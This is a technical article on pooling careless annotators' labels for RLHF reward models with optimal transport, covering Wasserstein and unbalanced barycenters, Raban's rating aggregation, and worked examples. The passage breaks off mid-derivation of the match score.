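# Unbalanced Wasserstein barycenters for pooling human feedback when some annotators are careless

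## Human feedback, careless labels and optimal transport

An unbalanced Wasserstein barycenter is a kind of average of several probability distributions in which probability far from the rest can count for less than its full share. Developers could use it when training AI systems on human feedback, where they have to combine the judgements of many people, some of whom answer carelessly.

Developers rely on such judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators (people who rate, label or compare model outputs) judge responses to a prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and train the language model towards responses with high scores. As *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard pipeline, developers fit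 the reward model to pooled judgements, so a careless label that survives the pooling affects the scores.

### From judgements to a reward model

Annotators usually compare two responses and pick one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard way to train on these choices. The reward model gives responses A and B the scores r_A and r_B, and the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into the probability that a person prefers A:

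P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss for one comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen response already scores much higher than the rejected one. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives A a 73% chance of winning, so picking A adds a loss of 0.31. Picking B adds 1.31, whether B is really better or the annotator hit the wrong button. Picking B also pushes on the score gap nearly three times as hard as picking A, because the slopes of the two losses are 0.73 and 0.27.

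Ratings lead to a simpler loss, the squared error. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had people grade each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, and used this loss to train a reward model to predict the grades. When several ratings of one response disagree, their mean minimizes the squared error, so training on the raw ratings implicitly averages them with equal weight.

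### Why each item gets few labels

Cost is the main reason so few annotators label each item. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that a single contractor labelled most comparisons. The original HelpSteer dataset had one annotator per response. Wang and colleagues raised this to at least three for HelpSteer2, with an average of 3.41, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked for three to five in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

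There is also a statistical case for collecting fewer labels per item on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies ranked systems more stably with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated fixed budgets in 15 settings, and spreading the labels over more items did better in all of them, significantly so in 14. Extra labels on the same item still helped, but less each time. In one of its datasets, the first additional vote cut the prediction error by 0.583 nats (a unit of information) and the second by 0.221. The advice depends on the goal, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that a related theoretical result, by Dorner and Hardt, holds for large budgets and under particular assumptions about binary comparisons.

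A developer who wants to catch carelessness on a given item typically has between one and five labels. There is nothing to pool with one label, and a single careless answer among three to five labels makes up between a fifth and a third of the evidence.

### Five kinds of faulty annotator

People give bad labels for reasons that include fatigue, subjective bias, inattention and lack of expertise, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). For pooling, the pattern of bad answers matters more than its cause. The table compares five patterns with a careful annotator's answers, using invented answers to five items that should be rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

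| Annotator | Answers to the five items |
|---|---|
| Careful | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Slips now and then | 1, 2, 3, 1, 5 |
| Clicks uniformly at random | 3, 1, 5, 5, 2 |
| Repeats one answer (straightlining) | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Reverses the scale | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Belongs to a group making the same mistake | 1, 2, 5, 4, 5, and so does every other member |

Strictly speaking, a label is careless if the annotator gave it without paying attention to the item. Random clicking and straightlining always fit this definition. But an annotator who reverses the scale may have read every word and only misunderstood which end means "good".

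Researchers on crowdsourcing describe these habits with a confusion matrix, a table of how probable each answer is for each correct answer. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) survey the main versions in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. In the simplest, an annotator gives the correct answer with some fixed probability and otherwise picks among the wrong ones with equal probability, which describes someone who makes occasional slips fairly well. The survey defines a spammer as an annotator whose answers do not depend on the correct answer. Random clickers and straightliners both meet that definition, although their labels look very different. A random clicker's answers are scattered over the whole scale, while a straightliner who always answers 4 is exactly right whenever the correct answer is 4.

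Pairwise choices have only two possible answers, and most patterns of careless labeling fall on a single scale. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each label a weight w, the probability that the label matches the true preference. An annotator who makes occasional mistakes has a w somewhat below 1. One who clicks at random has a w of ½, and their labels carry no information. An annotator who always picks the response on the left also averages ½, provided the developer shuffles the order. An annotator who always reverses the preference has a w of 0, but these labels are as informative as correct ones if the developer knows to flip them.

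Groups of annotators who make the same mistake are harder to describe with label weights, because a weight on one label cannot show that several labels share a cause. An ambiguous line in the guidelines can produce such mistakes without any collusion. Deliberate collusion is easier to simulate, and *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated it by adding fake workers who all gave the same randomly drawn label, until these workers supplied half of all labels.

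### Majority vote and linear pooling

Suppose five annotators rate a response 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Majority vote returns the most frequent answer, 4. The stray 1 cannot change that result, but the result also doesn't show that anyone disagreed. If three annotators answer 3, 4 and 5, the vote is tied. Ibrahim and colleagues note that majority vote implicitly assumes equally reliable annotators who err independently. If the three annotators who answered 4 in the first example all made the same mistake, majority vote returns the wrong rating.

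Linear pooling averages the annotators' probabilities for each answer separately. Each rating here counts as probability 1 on the chosen answer, so the pooled distribution puts 0.2 on answer 1, 0.6 on answer 4 and 0.2 on answer 5, with a mean of 3.6. Without the 1, the distribution is 0.75 on answer 4 and 0.25 on answer 5, with a mean of 4.25, so a single label moves the mean by 0.65. Linear pooling preserves the disagreement, but it gives the 1 the same probability as the 5, although the 5 is next to the other ratings and the 1 is three steps away.

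Dataset builders already discount outliers with cruder methods. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues collected up to five ratings per item and kept the three that agreed best. In the example, this keeps the three 4s and removes both the 5 and the 1. A rule that took distance into account could discount the 1 heavily and the 5 only a little, giving a result nearer 4.25. Whether it should discount the 1 depends on why the annotator gave it, and five ratings of one item aren't enough to tell. The 1 might come from a slip, a random click, a straightliner who always answers 1, a scale reverser who meant 5, or someone's sincere and considered opinion.

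### Moving one histogram onto another

Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with Gaspard Monge's 18th-century problem of moving earth efficiently, provides the notion of distance that linear pooling lacks. For example, ten people rate a response, and five give it a 3 and five a 4. In a second group of ten, two people give it a 3, five a 4 and three a 5. The probability that a distribution places on an answer is its mass there, so the first histogram has mass 0.5 on 3 and 0.5 on 4, while the second has 0.2 on 3, 0.5 on 4 and 0.3 on 5.

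Turning the first into the second requires a ground cost c(x, y), the cost of moving one unit of mass from answer x to answer y. Here it is the squared difference, (x − y)². Moving a mass of 0.3 straight from 3 to 5 costs 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Moving 0.3 from 3 to 4 and a different 0.3 from 4 to 5 costs only 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is the minimum. With squared differences, the arrangement with the lowest total cost keeps the mass in order, matching lowest to lowest and highest to highest.

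A transport plan is a table of how much mass moves from each answer to each other answer:

| From \ to | 3 | 4 | 5 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Column total | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

The row and column totals are the plan's marginals. In ordinary transport, the row totals must equal the first histogram and the column totals the second, so no mass is added or lost. If T_ij is the mass that moves from answer x_i to answer y_j, the optimal plan minimises Σ T_ij c(x_i, y_j) over all non-negative tables with the required marginals.

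When the ground cost is the squared difference, the square root of the minimum is the Wasserstein distance of order 2, written W₂. Here it is √0.6, or about 0.77. When the ground cost is the absolute difference |x − y|, the minimum is the distance of order 1, here 0.6. Both distances depend on how far apart the answers are. With squared differences, moving everything from 4 to 5 has a total cost of 1, and moving everything from 4 to 1 has a total cost of 9. The two changes would be equally large if the comparison were made one answer at a time.

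The Wasserstein barycenter uses these costs to define an average. Given annotators' distributions μ₁, …, μ_K and weights w₁, …, w_K that sum to 1, it is the distribution ν that minimises

w₁ W₂²(μ₁, ν) + … + w_K W₂²(μ_K, ν).

*Fairness Explainability using Optimal Transport with Applications in Image Classification* (2023) describes the Wasserstein barycenter as a representative distribution lying between the given ones, and credits Agueh and Carlier (2011) with the conditions under which it exists and is unique. Other ground costs can replace the squared difference. If one annotator puts all mass on 2 and another puts all mass on 4, linear pooling puts half the mass on each, while the barycenter with equal weights puts all of it on 3. The consensus (the pooling method's output) can therefore be an answer that no annotator gave.

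One more definition completes the kit. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence also measures how far one set of masses u departs from another set v, but it works answer by answer and without a ground cost. *RadOT-Eval* (2026), a paper on scoring radiology reports, gives the form that covers masses which need not sum to one:

KL(u ‖ v) = Σ (u_i log(u_i / v_i) − u_i + v_i).

The divergence is zero when u and v are identical. If v has mass 0.2 on some answer and u has only 0.1 there, that answer contributes 0.031. If u has no mass there, it contributes the full 0.2. Removing mass from an answer therefore adds little to the divergence at first, but each further reduction of the same size adds more. The divergence also depends on the order of its arguments, and it is infinite if u has mass on an answer where v has none.

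Unbalanced transport lets the marginals of the transport plan differ from the two distributions but penalizes the difference, often with a KL divergence. Mass that would have to move far can then stay partly unmatched.

### What researchers have published so far

The necessary mathematics has already been published. Because the ordinary barycenter is sensitive to outliers, Cheng and Liu (2026) propose a robust version in *Robust Wasserstein barycenter*, prove existence and consistency, and test it on images and financial data. In *Robust Barycenter Estimation using Semi-Unbalanced Neural Optimal Transport*, Gazdieva, Choi and colleagues (2025) compute a barycenter that relaxes only the input marginals, and show that it resists outliers. *On Barycenter Computation* (2024) does the same for Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions and explains that the inputs should be relaxed because they may contain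 outliers, while the barycenter needs no relaxing because it is the distribution being sought.

Raban (2024), in *How should we aggregate ratings?*, pools people's ratings with ordinary Wasserstein barycenters. Each distribution describes one person's rating habits across many items, and the barycenter serves as a common scale for generous and stingy raters. The method does not discount any rater. Pan and colleagues discount suspect preference labels using partial transport, which moves only a chosen fraction of the mass. But they match a whole dataset of labels to a reward model's predictions and never average annotators with one another. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) similarly uses partial transport to find and flip doubtful verdicts by an AI judge.

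*Wasserstein Barycenter Model Ensembling* (2019) is the nearest precedent. It pooled the outputs of several machine-learning models with unbalanced barycenters and improved accuracy on images that can carry several labels. Trained models don't make errors out of boredom or by clicking at random, so the result is little evidence of how the method would handle careless people. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of an unbalanced barycenter on labels from human annotators, or a comparison with majority vote and averaging on such labels. Using unbalanced barycenters to pool human feedback is still a proposal, and worked numbers for it are calculated from the definitions rather than measured.

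## Turning labels into distributions and averaging them with an ordinary barycenter

A barycenter averages distributions, but most annotators only click one answer. A developer therefore has to decide how to turn the clicks into distributions and what transport cost to set for moving mass between answers. Both decisions affect the consensus. With some choices, the ordinary barycenter reduces to a familiar rule, such as the mean or a majority vote.

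### Three ways to represent feedback

| Distribution | Data it requires | What the barycenter averages |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's answers to one item | Repeated answers, or answers with stated probabilities | Opinions on that item |
| One annotator's answers to many items | Many ratings per annotator, with a record of who gave each | Habits in using the scale |
| One group's answers to one item | Several annotators per group, with a record of who belongs to which | Group opinions on that item |

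A developer can get one annotator's distribution on one item by asking for a probability ("70% sure that A is better") or by showing the same item several times. Repetition is expensive, five repeats can only produce probabilities in steps of 0.2, and the annotator may remember the earlier answer. Usually there is only one rating and no stated confidence, so the distribution puts all its mass on the chosen answer.

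A histogram of one annotator's answers across many items doesn't require repeated questions, but it doesn't show which item received which answer. The careful annotator and the scale reverser in the earlier table have identical histograms because each gave every answer once. A barycenter of such histograms describes how annotators typically use the scale, but it can't be used on its own to rate a particular response.

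When each distribution represents a group of annotators, the barycenter depends on how the developer forms the groups. Suppose four people rate a response 1, 1, 5 and 5. If each group of two contains one 1 and one 5, the groups have identical distributions, and the barycenter also has half its mass on 1 and half on 5. If the two 1s form one group and the two 5s the other, the barycenter under squared cost puts all its mass on 3, a rating nobody gave. Linear pooling puts half the mass on 1 and half on 5 in both cases. A barycenter over groups makes most sense when the groups differ in leniency, so that one group's ratings are a shifted version of the other's, and little sense when the groups have reached opposite verdicts.

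### Choosing the ground cost

The absolute and squared differences between ratings from 1 to 5 both treat the steps between neighbouring answers as equal. Raban points out that this may be wrong, since the difference in quality between a 2 and a 4 need not match that between a 4 and a 6. A developer who knows that a 1 means "unusable" can place the five answers unevenly on a line, say at 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and 4, and calculate the costs from those positions.

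Harm categories and reasons for rejecting a response have no natural order. The simplest option for them is a unit cost, which is 0 for leaving mass where it is and 1 for moving it to any other answer. The transport cost is then the total mass moved, and all confusions are equally bad. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves that any distance between answers can replace the unit cost and still give a distance between distributions. The distance between answers must be symmetric, be zero only between an answer and itself, and obey the triangle inequality, so that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

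If the categories form a tree, path length is such a distance. Suppose "abuse" and "cybercrime" branch from the root, "hate speech" and "harassment" sit under "abuse", "malware" sits under "cybercrime", and every branch has length 1. The distance from hate speech to harassment is then 2, and the distance from hate speech to malware is 4. Peyré also gives a shortcut for computing the transport cost between two distributions on a tree. Each branch contributes its length times the difference between the masses that the two distributions place below it, and the transport cost is the sum of these contributions.

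*Wasserstein Barycenter Model Ensembling* tried several costs of this kind on machine-learning models' predictions. Practitioners usually combine these with an arithmetic mean, which is linear pooling, or with a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities. The paper shows that both means are also barycenters, but for distances that ignore how the classes relate. The arithmetic mean minimises the weighted sum of squared Euclidean distances, and the geometric mean minimises the weighted sum of KL divergences. The geometric mean fails for human labels when annotators give one answer each and don't all agree, because every answer then gets zero probability from at least one annotator and the product is zero everywhere.

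The paper used the Wasserstein distance instead, with costs based on word embeddings (coordinates for words, learned from text) or on ratings of how close two synonyms are. It also lists a third option, penalties that the user sets for confusing two classes. The models can use different sets of labels, because the cost only has to link each model's labels to the consensus labels. This could help a developer who bought five-point ratings from one vendor and seven-point ratings from another.

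Transport costs based on word embeddings are risky for safety labels, however. Opposites such as "safe" and "unsafe" occur in similar sentences, so their embeddings are often close together, and confusing them would have one of the lowest costs despite being the most serious mistake. The paper used unbalanced barycenters to handle differences in the models' total scores, not to discount unreliable models. When an image can carry several labels, a model's scores don't sum to one, and the totals vary between models.

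Pairwise choices have only two answers, so there is only one cost to set. Raising it from 1 to 10 multiplies the objective by 10 but leaves the barycenter unchanged. If annotators can also say "slightly better" or "much better", their answers form an ordered scale, and the costs for ratings apply.

### Averaging quantile functions

For ratings on a line with squared cost, the barycenter has an explicit formula. It uses the quantile function Q(r), which is the smallest answer x for which the mass at or below x is at least r. If ten annotators' ratings are sorted from lowest to highest, Q(0.3) is the third rating.

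The cheapest transport plan keeps mass in order, so it matches people at the same position in the two queues. This gives

W₂²(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ (Q_μ(r) − Q_ν(r))² dr.

With annotators' distributions μ₁, …, μ_K and weights w₁, …, w_K, the barycenter ν therefore minimises

∫₀¹ [w₁ (Q₁(r) − Q_ν(r))² + … + w_K (Q_K(r) − Q_ν(r))²] dr.

Each position r can now be handled separately. The number with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to Q₁(r), …, Q_K(r) is their weighted mean, so

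Q_ν(r) = w₁Q₁(r) + … + w_K Q_K(r).

The solutions found separately at each position r together form a valid quantile function. A quantile function can never decrease as r grows, and an average of non-decreasing functions with non-negative weights is itself non-decreasing.

The two groups of ten people from the earlier transport example show how this works.

| Position in the queue | First group | Second group | Average |
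|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

With equal weights, the barycenter has mass 0.2 on 3, 0.3 on 3.5, 0.2 on 4 and 0.3 on 4.5. Linear pooling gives 0.35 on 3, 0.5 on 4 and 0.15 on 5. The barycenter is less spread out, with a variance of 0.31 against 0.46, because linear pooling adds the difference between the groups to the variation within them.

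Both results have a mean of 3.8. The two means always match because the mean of a squared-cost barycenter equals the weighted average of the input means, as Peyré proves. A developer who trains a reward model on mean ratings would therefore gain nothing by replacing linear pooling with an ordinary squared-cost barycenter. The choice can matter only if training uses more of the distribution than its mean.

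The barycenter in the example also contains 3.5 and 4.5, which were not options on the form. If the developer allows only whole numbers, the best choice at each position is the whole number nearest to the average. Here, 3.5 and 4.5 are each equally close to two whole numbers, so several barycenters are equally good, with means ranging from 3.5 to 4.1. Restricting the consensus to the original scale can therefore shift its mean by up to half a point.

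### One rating per annotator: mean, median or most frequent answer

When annotator k gives only the rating x_k, there is just one possible transport plan, which moves everything to x_k. The total cost of a consensus ν is then

Σ_y ν(y) [w₁c(y, x₁) + … + w_K c(y, x_K)].

The bracket is the cost of choosing y as the consensus, and the whole expression averages this cost over ν. The minimizing ν puts all its mass on the y with the lowest cost. With squared cost, that y is the weighted mean of the ratings; with absolute cost, it is their weighted median; and with unit cost, it is the answer with the most total weight. For the earlier ratings 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1, the median and the majority vote are both 4.

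Apart from ties, a barycenter of single ratings is therefore always a single answer, however much the annotators disagree. Under squared cost, five ratings of 4 give a consensus of 4, and so do the ratings 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. Linear pooling would preserve the difference between these two sets. A developer who uses the barycenter can still recover some of that difference by storing the minimum cost with the consensus. Under squared cost, this minimum is the variance of the ratings, which is 0 for the five 4s and 0.8 for the mixed set.

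For full distributions on a line, the barycenter under absolute cost takes the median of the annotators' values at each quantile, whereas squared cost takes the mean. If the number of annotators is odd and their weights are equal, each median is an answer that some annotator gave, so no half-points appear.

### Two options: weighted median and majority vote

Suppose annotator k gives option A the probability p, and the consensus gives it q. A transport plan between these two distributions has only one free entry, the mass s that stays on A. The marginals fix the rest: p − s moves from A to B, and q − s moves from B to A. With unit cost, the total is

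(p − s) + (q − s) = p + q − 2s.

The mass s that stays on A cannot exceed p or q. The cost is lowest when s equals the smaller of the two, which makes it |p − q|.

The barycenter therefore minimises w₁|q − p₁| + … + w_K|q − p_K|. A small increase in q raises the terms for annotators whose probabilities are below q and lowers the terms for those above it. The sum is smallest where the weights on the two sides balance, which is at the weighted median. For five equally weighted annotators with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the median and the mean are both 0.7. If the last annotator says 0 instead of 0.5, linear pooling falls to 0.6 and the barycenter stays at 0.7.

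When each annotator picks an option, every p is 0 or 1. The weighted median is then a weighted majority vote, equal to 1 if the annotators who chose A hold more than half the weight and 0 if they hold less. In a tie, all values of q from 0 to 1 are equally good. Squaring the unit cost makes no difference, because 1² = 1.

For ordinary preference labels, then, the barycenter offers nothing new, and it discards the size of the majority, which linear pooling keeps. The barycenter gives A a probability of 1 after either a 3–2 or a 5–0 vote, while linear pooling gives 0.6 and 1. A developer can use the 0.6 in training by weighting the Bradley–Terry losses for the two outcomes by 0.6 and 0.4. The combined loss is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the 3–2 vote is instead recorded as a probability of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

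### Correcting for personal rating scales

Raban's method uses histograms over many items, and the barycenter is only one part of it. The method assumes that every item has a true quality x between 0 and 1, which annotator k converts into a rating φ_k(x). The personal scale function φ_k can stretch or squeeze the scale, and it can also reorder the items, since people disagree about which are better. The developer sees only the ratings, not x or φ_k.

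Many combinations of qualities and scale functions would produce the same ratings, so Raban adds two assumptions:

- **Consensus scale.** The distribution of true qualities is the squared-cost barycenter of the rating histograms in the whole population of annotators.
- **Consensus order.** If every rating is converted to this common scale, better items receive higher ratings on average.

Both are partly definitions of "quality". If every annotator reversed the scale, we could not detect it with any amount of data. Raban uses this case to explain why an assumption about order is necessary.

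The estimator has two steps. Let F_k(r) be the share of annotator k's ratings that are no higher than r, and let Q̄ be the quantile function of the barycenter, which is the average of the annotators' quantile functions. If an item has the ratings r₁, …, r_K, its score after the first step is

R₀ = [Q̄(F₁(r₁)) + … + Q̄(F_K(r_K))] / K.

Each term converts a rating's position among that annotator's own ratings into the value at the same position on the common scale. The second step does the same for the scores R₀. If G(R₀) is the share of items whose first-step score is no higher than R₀, the final rating is R = Q̄(G(R₀)).

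Three invented annotators, who rate three responses from 1 to 10, show what the steps do:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Annotator 2 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Annotator 3 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Plain average | 5.67 | 6.33 | 9 |
| After the first step | 6.33 | 5.67 | 9 |
| Final rating | 7 | 5 | 9 |

The annotators' lowest ratings are 1, 7 and 7, which average 5. Their middle ratings average 7 and their highest average 9, so the common scale is 5, 7 and 9. Annotators 2 and 3 both prefer X to Y, but the plain average puts Y first because annotator 1 rates Y four points above X, while the other two rate X only one point above Y. On the common scale, each annotator separates them by two points, so X comes first. This correction is right if annotator 1 habitually leaves wide gaps between ratings, but it discards information if annotator 1 really found X terrible.

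### Why the plain average fails

When all annotators agree on the order of the items, Raban proves that the plain average, the first-step score and the final rating are identical, and that they are consistent, meaning they converge to the true value as the number of annotators grows. Differences in scale alone are therefore harmless under this model, but problems arise when annotators also disagree about order.

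Raban's counterexample spreads the true qualities evenly between ¼ and ¾. Each annotator multiplies an item's distance from ½ by a random factor whose size averages 1, and some annotators also reverse the direction. If a quarter of all annotators do this, regardless of the size of their factor, their ratings cancel those of another quarter. The average then halves each item's distance from ½, so an item of quality 0.7 ends up at 0.6, and recruiting more annotators doesn't help. The first-step scores shrink in the same way, but the second step restores the spread because it takes the final values from the barycenter. In a simulation with a quarter of annotators reversed, Raban's estimator had a clearly smaller error than the plain average.

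The plain average still puts the items in the right order in this example but gets their scale wrong, which may not matter to a developer who only wants to know which response is better. The plain average can also order items differently from Raban's estimator, as it does for the invented annotators above. The theory doesn't establish that the plain average's order is worse in such cases, because the model defines the correct order as the one that converted ratings produce on average.

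### How many ratings the theorems require

If K annotators rate all M items, the expected error of Raban's estimator on the 0-to-1 scale is at most

1/(2√K) + 4M e^(−Kδ²/8),

where δ is the smallest gap between the average converted ratings of any two items. The first term comes from estimating the common scale and the second from the risk of putting items in the wrong order. For a fixed set of items, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. No estimator can improve on this rate in general, because even when everyone agrees on the order, averaging the ratings converges at this speed.

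The second term can stay large even with many annotators when some items are close in quality. With 100 items and a smallest gap of 0.1, it takes about 8,500 annotators to bring the term below 0.01.

Annotators rarely rate every item, so Raban proves a further theorem for incomplete data, which adds two conditions. First, who rates which item must be independent of the annotators' scale functions. This is plausible if the developer assigns items at random, but doubtful if annotators choose their own tasks. Second, the items an annotator rates must, on average, give an accurate picture of that annotator's quantile function. This condition fails badly for people who rate very few items, since a single rating gives no information about how widely a person spreads their ratings. Raban notes that the condition could be weakened to hold only in the limit of many items per annotator.

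Under these conditions, the 1/√K rate still holds if every item has at least (64/δ²) log K ratings. For a gap of δ = 0.1, that is 6,400 × log K ratings per item. The constants are deliberately loose, and the method may work with far fewer ratings, but the theorem does not cover datasets with three to five labels per item.

### Results on anime ratings

Raban tested the estimator on data from MyAnimeList, a website where people rate Japanese animation from 1 to 10. The dataset has more than 46 million ratings of over 14,000 titles by more than 300,000 users. Raban removed users and titles with fewer than ten ratings.

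Two statistics, both between 0 and 1, describe how much these users agreed. The first measures how similar the users' histograms are in shape and was 0.814. The second also takes into account which titles received which ratings and was only 0.178. The users thus had fairly similar scales and disagreed mostly about the titles themselves. A developer could calculate both statistics on annotation data before deciding whether to correct for personal scales.

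Raban then ranked the titles with each method and looked at how users had rated the ones at the top.

| Measure | Plain average | Raban's estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean user rating, top 50 | 8.89 | 8.98 |
| Share of ratings at or above the user's own average, top 50 | 64.9% | 70.0% |
| Mean user rating, top 100 | 8.80 | 8.88 |
| Share of ratings at or above the user's own average, top 100 | 61.8% | 64.4% |
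| Agreement with the majority on pairs of titles | 85.47% | 85.15% |

The estimator's lists did slightly better on every measure of user satisfaction. But users choose what they watch, so a title with a small, devoted audience can score well without being a good recommendation for others. Raban acknowledges that a randomised trial would be more convincing. The test closest to preference labelling checked how often each ranking agreed with the majority of users who had rated both titles in a pair. The plain average was ahead on this test by a third of a percentage point. A Bradley–Terry ranking based on the same pairs agreed with the majority 49.79% of the time, no better than chance. Raban concludes that the model may be unsuitable for comparisons derived from ratings, although the fitting method could also explain the poor result.

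All these users rated titles voluntarily, and the experiments did not add careless ones. A straightliner who always answers 4 has no rating above 4, so the first step converts each of those 4s to the highest value on the common scale. This adds the same amount to every item and leaves their order unchanged. The straightliner does distort the barycenter, because their histogram has no spread. Adding this annotator to the three in the example above narrows the common scale from 5, 7 and 9 to 4.75, 6.25 and 7.75.

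### How one outlying annotator shifts the consensus

Suppose four annotators each give a response a 50% chance of deserving a 4 and a 50% chance of deserving a 5. A fifth puts all mass on 1. With equal weights, the pooling methods give the following results:

| Method | Consensus | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The four alone, any method | 0.5 on 4, 0.5 on 5 | 4.5 |
| Linear pooling | 0.2 on 1, 0.4 on 4, 0.4 on 5 | 3.8 |
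| Squared-cost barycenter | 0.5 on 3.4, 0.5 on 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Squared-cost barycenter, whole numbers only | 0.5 on 3, 0.5 on 4 | 3.5 |
| Absolute-cost barycenter | 0.5 on 4, 0.5 on 5 | 4.5 |

The squared-cost barycenter lowers the mean exactly as much as linear pooling does, and it also hides the cause. After linear pooling, a developer can still see an isolated mass of 0.2 on answer 1 and investigate it. In the barycenter, the fifth annotator has shifted all the mass downwards, leaving none on answer 1. Rounding to whole numbers enlarges the shift here, since one annotator in five then lowers the entire consensus by a full point.

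*Wasserstein Barycenter Model Ensembling* proves that the barycenter's squared Wasserstein distance from the truth is at most four times the weighted average of the inputs' squared distances from the truth. This bound is reassuring when all the inputs are fairly good, but a single very bad input raises the average and therefore the bound.

With absolute cost, the fifth annotator has no effect on the consensus in this example, just as with a median, and medians of distributions are themselves a robust pooling method. This protection holds as long as the careless annotators have less than half the weight and the careful ones largely agree. But it also discards useful information. If three annotators answer 3 and two answer 5, the absolute-cost consensus is 3, even though the two careful people who answered 5 may have had good reasons for a higher rating.

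Squared and absolute cost differ in how strongly an answer pulls on the consensus. Under squared cost, the pull grows in proportion to distance, so an answer three points away pulls three times as hard as one that is one point away. Under absolute cost, the pull is the same at every distance. To discount a stray 1 while still counting a 3 or a 5, we would need a cost whose pull weakens once an answer is far from the rest.

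## Letting badly matching mass go unmatched

Unbalanced transport can provide such a cost because it can leave mass far from the consensus partly unmatched, at a penalty. Whether this helps against a stray rating depends on which of the plan's totals the developer allows to change. The version that researchers on robust barycenters recommend has no effect when each annotator gives a single rating.

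### Three relaxed problems

Let μ be an annotator's distribution, ν the consensus, and r and t the row and column totals of the transport plan T. The relaxed problems differ from ordinary transport in what they require of r and t.

| Problem | What the plan minimises | Conditions on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Σ T_ij c(x_i, y_j) | r = μ and t = ν |
| Semi-unbalanced | Σ T_ij c(x_i, y_j) + τ KL(r ‖ μ) | t = ν |
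| Two-sided unbalanced | Σ T_ij c(x_i, y_j) + τ KL(r ‖ μ) + τ KL(t ‖ ν) | None |
| Partial | Σ T_ij c(x_i, y_j) | r ≤ μ, t ≤ ν, total mass κ |

In the semi-unbalanced problem, the plan must fill the whole consensus, but it can draw more heavily on some of the annotator's answers than on others. The two-sided problem also lets the plan leave part of the consensus unfilled, so the total mass it moves can drop below 1. The partial problem has no penalty. Instead, the developer chooses a fraction κ between 0 and 1, and the plan moves exactly that much mass in the way that minimizes the transport objective.

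The relaxation parameter τ sets the penalty for changing a total. Peyré proves that a relaxed plan is always an ordinary optimal plan between two adjusted distributions. The developer can therefore treat the problem as adjusting μ (and, in the two-sided case, ν), with a penalty of τ times the KL divergence, and then transporting mass in the ordinary way. When τ is very large, the penalty prevents any adjustment and the problem reduces to ordinary transport. When τ is small, the plan moves mass only over short distances.

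Because τ has the same units as the ground cost, only the ratio c/τ affects the consensus. Multiplying all costs by 10 leaves the ordinary barycenter unchanged, but in the unbalanced problem it has the same effect as dividing τ by 10. A value of τ chosen for a five-point scale therefore doesn't carry over to a hundred-point scale.

Other penalties can replace the KL divergence. Peyré compares it with total variation, which penalizes each unit of unmatched mass equally and so tends to keep mass or drop it entirely, whereas the KL divergence scales mass up or down smoothly.

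Each relaxed problem has its own barycenter. For the semi-unbalanced and two-sided versions, it is the probability distribution ν with the smallest weighted sum of relaxed costs to μ₁, …, μ_K. *The multi-marginal optimal partial transport problem* (Kitagawa and Pass, 2014) gives the partial barycenter ν total mass κ rather than 1, so the plan fills the consensus completely and takes from each annotator the portion of mass κ that fits it best.

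### Relaxing only the annotators' side

Gazdieva and colleagues relax only the inputs because the outliers are there, and they consider two-sided relaxation "not practically meaningful" for barycenters. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) also relax only the inputs for this reason in *On Robust Optimal Transport*.

The argument is convincing when each input is a large sample with a few bad points. Gazdieva and colleagues, for example, average distributions of images, so the plan can draw less on the odd images and more on the others. The same applies to an annotator who rates an item ten times and makes one mistake. But if an annotator rates the item only once and that rating is bad, the plan has no good mass from that annotator to use instead.

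### The match score

Both unbalanced costs have simple formulas when the consensus is a single answer y. Suppose the annotator gives answer x_i the probability p_i, and let c_i = c(x_i, y). Every route in the plan now ends at y, so the plan reduces to a list of masses t_i, one for each of the annotator's answers. The match score

S = Σ p_i e^(−c_i/τ)

measures how much of the annotator's mass is near y. It is 1 if all of the mass is on y and approaches 0 if all of it is far away.

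In the semi-unbalanced problem, the masses t_i must add up to 1, because the plan has to fill the consensus. The cost is then

Σ t_i c_i + τ Σ t_i log(t_i/p_i) = τ Σ t_i log(t_i / (p_i e^(−c_i/τ))).

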